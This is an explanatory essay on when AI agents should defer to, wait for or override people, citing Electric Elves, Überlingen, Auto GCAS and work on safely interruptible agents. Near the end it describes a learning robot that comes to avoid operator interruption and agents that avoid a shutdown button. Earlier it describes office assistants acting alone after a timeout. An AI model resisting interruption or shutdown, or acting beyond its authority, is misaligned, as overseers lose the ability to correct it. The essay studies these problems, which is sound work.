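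In some tasks, people would do best to delegate everything to the AI. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* reports three experiments in which people classified images alone and with an AI. People improved when they could pass images to the AI, but the team still did worse than the AI by itself. Keeping some images helps only if a person can recognise which ones she would get right and the AI would get wrong.

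People can delegate better if someone tells them what the AI is good at. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), participants received information about the AI, the task or both before they chose which cases to hand over. This significantly improved the team's performance, and different kinds of information changed people's choices in different ways. The trivia players, by contrast, started with only the AIs' nicknames and had to learn from mistakes that lost them points.

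An AI can also delegate decisions to people. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI passed some cases to people. This improved people's performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew the AI was choosing the cases. An AI can use its own uncertainty to decide what to pass on, so people don't have to guess where it is weak. But it has the same blind spot as any router, so the developer still needs a way to claim decisions like the one about the invoices.

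## What should happen when there is no time to ask or no answer comes?

Even when a team knows who should decide, it may not get a decision in time. The developer may be on a train when the agent asks about the old invoices, and pilots may have only seconds to avoid a collision. An agent therefore needs a plan for when no answer comes, and a team that has no time to talk needs to know beforehand whose decision counts.

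### Asking with a time limit

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent works out in advance. For example, H(5)A means that the human has control for five minutes, and if she hasn't decided by then, the agent decides. Another kind of step, written D, changes the team's arrangements to allow more time for the decision, such as by postponing a meeting.

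The expected payoff of a strategy depends on how good each side's decision would be, how likely the person is to answer by a given moment, and how much the delay has cost by then. For "ask, wait until time T, then decide alone", it is

Σ P(answer at t) × [H − W(t)] + P(no answer by T) × [A − W(T)],

where the sum covers every moment t up to T. H is the value of the person's decision, A is the value of the agent's own, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until t.

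If answers arrive at a rate of r per minute, waiting gains r × (H − A) points per minute on average. The best T is the time at which each further minute of delay starts to lose more points than that, and the agent should then stop waiting and decide.

Suppose the server's disk is filling up while the agent waits to hear about the invoices. Before subtracting anything for asking or oversight, the developer's decision is worth 9.5 points and deleting without her is worth 4.5, a difference of 5. Suppose also that a delay of t minutes loses 0.05 × t² points, which is 0.2 points after two minutes and 5 after ten. After t minutes, waiting one more minute loses about 0.1 × t points. If the developer is at her desk and takes five minutes to answer on average, r is 0.2 and waiting gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 point per minute. The loss from another minute reaches 1 point at t = 10, so the agent should wait up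 to ten minutes for her answer.

| Plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Delete at once | 4.5 |
| Wait 5 minutes, then delete | 7.0 |
| Wait 10 minutes, then delete | 7.3 |
| Wait 20 minutes, then delete | 7.1 |
| Wait until she answers | 7.0 |

The exact limit on waiting matters little when she is at her desk, but a great deal when she is travelling and takes an hour on average to answer. The best wait then falls to 50 seconds, and waiting until she answers would average about −350 points if the loss from delay kept growing in the same way.

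The result also depends on what the agent does when time runs out. Archiving the invoices instead of deleting them was worth 7.5 points. If the agent falls back on archiving, her answer adds only 2 points, so the agent should wait just four minutes. The average payoff then rises from 7.3 to 8.1.

A time limit isn't always useful. If delay loses a steady 0.5 points per minute and the developer is at her desk, every minute of waiting gains more than it loses, so the agent should wait until she answers. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the chance of an answer stays constant however long the silence has lasted. In practice, a long silence often means that the person has gone home, which is a reason to set a limit even when the loss per minute is steady.

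Gaining time can be better than either deciding or waiting. Suppose the agent can free some disk space by compressing log files, which loses 1 point and resets the clock. After ten minutes of silence, doing this and waiting another ten is worth 7.3 − 1 = 6.3 points, compared with 4.5 for deleting the invoices. The extra ten minutes would add almost nothing if she takes an hour to answer on average, and the agent won't need them if she answers within seconds. Gaining time is therefore most valuable when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high, as Scerri and colleagues also found.

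### The office assistants that waited

The theory came out of failures in a real system called Electric Elves, a team of software assistants for a research group. Scerri and colleagues worked with it at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations.

The first version of Friday learned from each user's past choices when to make a decision itself and when to hand it to the user. Once it had handed over a decision, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because Friday was still waiting to hear whether a user would attend.

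The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. This helped at first, but when the assistants ran around the clock, one wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the limit expired. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give.

A single time limit couldn't work because users' response times varied too much. On average, they took five minutes to respond at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when deciding whether to give a presentation. If the chance of an answer is constant over time, 63% of users would answer within five minutes at their workstations, but only 8% on a handheld and 0.2% when deciding about a presentation. In the last two cases, Friday asked the user but nearly always made the decision itself.

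One Friday agent also postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Each delay followed a rule the agent had learned, but the rule didn't account for the other people's growing annoyance. A single longer delay would have been better, and an agent can discover that only by planning several steps ahead.

The next version did this with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a sequence of actions when their results are uncertain. It took into account where the user was, how important the meeting was and how much trouble a delay would cause. The researchers report that over several months it made many thousands of decisions about control, and that these were consistently sensible. Some users still wanted to make certain decisions themselves, whatever the calculation recommended, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions. Claude Code's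 "deny" and "ask" rules give users a similar power.

### Two orders at Überlingen

When a decision must be made within seconds, there may be no time to find out what the other side knows. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and issues an advisory to climb or descend if a collision is close. When both aircraft have the system, one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

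On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller in Zurich instructs the Tupolev to descend |
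| About 35 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't take it in |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

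The controller couldn't have known about the advisory when he gave his instruction, because TCAS didn't transmit it to the ground. His radar couldn't have shown the Boeing descending until 20 seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought the danger was over and turned to another aircraft, whose radio call overlapped with the Boeing's report.

He was also working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody had told him. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't get through by telephone.

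Either TCAS or the controller could have kept the aircraft apart. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Likewise, each of the two best policies in the game with two numbers worked only if both sides chose the same one.

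The crews had no clear rule for that choice. International procedures let pilots use their own judgement, while the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority. The BFU objected to letting pilots decide because a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS has.

### The rule that followed

The International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its procedures in 2003. Its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for following a collision-avoidance advisory: the controller may not know about it, and the other aircraft may be manoeuvring to match it. The paper also describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, in which a crew followed a controller's instruction against an advisory.

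Under the current rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if the controller has instructed otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The pilots then return to the controller's instructions.

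The machine therefore has precedence only briefly, for one kind of decision. An ACAS II Bulletin for crews and controllers explains that the controller's clearance comes first at all other times, and that pilots must not use the TCAS display to start avoiding traffic on their own.

A rule also has to work when people are under pressure. The journalist David Learmount describes a later incident in which a Boeing 767 crew again followed a controller's instruction, climbing despite an advisory to descend. The other aircraft was also climbing, as its own advisory required, and the two missed each other by 120 metres vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

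A coding agent could also receive conflicting orders, for instance from a developer and an automated reviewer. This conflict is usually easier to handle because the agent, unlike an airliner, can stop. A company can often let either the developer or the reviewer halt the agent, and decide whose order takes precedence only for cases where stopping would do damage.

### Taking over at the last moment

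Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, or become so absorbed in a target that they don't notice they are about to hit the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 then takes control and pulls the aircraft up without the pilot's confirmation.

Asking would be pointless even if the pilot could answer, because a pilot hardly ever has a reason to fly into the ground, whereas the developer may know a reason to keep the invoices. When no answer would change the action, the value of information is zero. According to Defence Blog, the system has an override, so the pilot also keeps some control.

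The harder decision is when to take over. According to Air Combat Command, one of the US Air Force's design requirements is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Pilots dive towards the ground on purpose and nearly always pull up in time. Suppose pilots make 1,000 dives that come within five seconds of the last safe moment to pull up, and recover from all but one. A system that took over five seconds early would save that one pilot but interrupt the other 999 dives unnecessarily. If it waited until the last safe moment, it could save the same pilot and interrupt far fewer dives.

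The waiting rule leads to the same conclusion. Delay does no harm while the aircraft can still recover, but past that point the aircraft is lost. The best time to take over is therefore just before then, with a small margin for error.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Edwards AFB reported that it saved a trainee who had blacked out in a turn. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s and gave the same totals, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths.

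The number of saves is good evidence that Auto GCAS works in emergencies, but it doesn't show how often the system has pulled an aircraft up needlessly. Its success is also hard to repeat in office work, because Auto GCAS can calculate how much height a recovery needs, while a coding agent can seldom determine exactly when a mistake will become permanent or whether its user would consider it a mistake.

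### Interrupting an agent that learns

People also need to take control from machines, as users do when they interrupt a coding agent. But an agent that learns from experience might learn to avoid being interrupted.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that lead to more reward. In the paper's model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action with one the person chose. The agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, so that it neither avoids the person nor seeks her out.

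Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points by delivering a load through a short aisle and 8 by taking a long one. In the short aisle, the operator stops it half the time to let a forklift pass, and a stopped trip earns nothing. Two standard learning methods treat this differently:

- **Sarsa** values a step by the action that actually came next. At the crossing, the next action is "continue" half the time and "stop" half the time, so the short aisle seems to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. The robot learns to take the long aisle, where the operator doesn't stop it.
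- **Q-learning** values a step by the best action available next, whether or not the robot took it. Continuing is worth 10 points, so the robot keeps using the short aisle and the operator can keep stopping it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change, which is to use the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed. They extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn in any environment a computer could simulate, as long as nothing in it happens by chance.

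The method works only if the robot still gets enough chances to try every action. If the operator stopped it at every crossing, it could never learn that continuing earns 10 points. The robot must also record a stop as a different action, not as the result of trying to continue. Otherwise even Q-learning would lower its estimate of the short aisle's value.

The proof also does not cover every reason an agent might resist being stopped. An agent that plans ahead may work out that being stopped would keep it from reaching its goal, even if no interruption has ever affected its learning. Carey's agents avoided the shutdown button for this kind of reason.

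Ignoring interruptions can also waste information. The robot is right to learn nothing from stopping for a forklift at the crossing, because the forklift isn't evidence about which aisle is better. But if the developer stops an agent from deleting invoices, the agent should treat that as evidence that she may need them, as the AI does in the Off-Switch Game. An agent therefore needs to learn from her reason for stopping it without learning to avoid situations where she can stop it. This is easier if she can tell it why she intervened.

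### Defaults for unanswered requests

Coding agents in 2026 handle a missing answer in several ways. Claude Code's Manual mode is closest to strategy H because an action that needs the user's approval doesn't run until she gives it. This protects the invoices overnight, but a prompt about a temporary file could delay the work just as long.

Automated review avoids most of these waits, but not all. Codex sometimes stops to ask the user after its reviewer denies an action, and Claude Code returns control to the user after repeated blocks. Either way, the session then waits for someone who may have left hours ago.

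A better default would depend on what the agent can undo. The agent can continue with reversible work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the delay starts to cause problems, it can replace the action it asked about with a reversible one, such as archiving the invoices. It shouldn't treat silence as approval for an irreversible step, since silence usually shows only that the person hasn't answered. If the agent can neither continue safely nor find a substitute, it should stop and record what it was waiting for.

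Stopping is not always safe either. If the disk fills up at three in the morning, the company's database may fail and lose new orders. The developer can prepare for this with a standing rule that lets the agent archive old files when free space falls below 5%. Like the rule for TCAS, it would hand over one narrow decision in advance, for when there is no time to discuss it.
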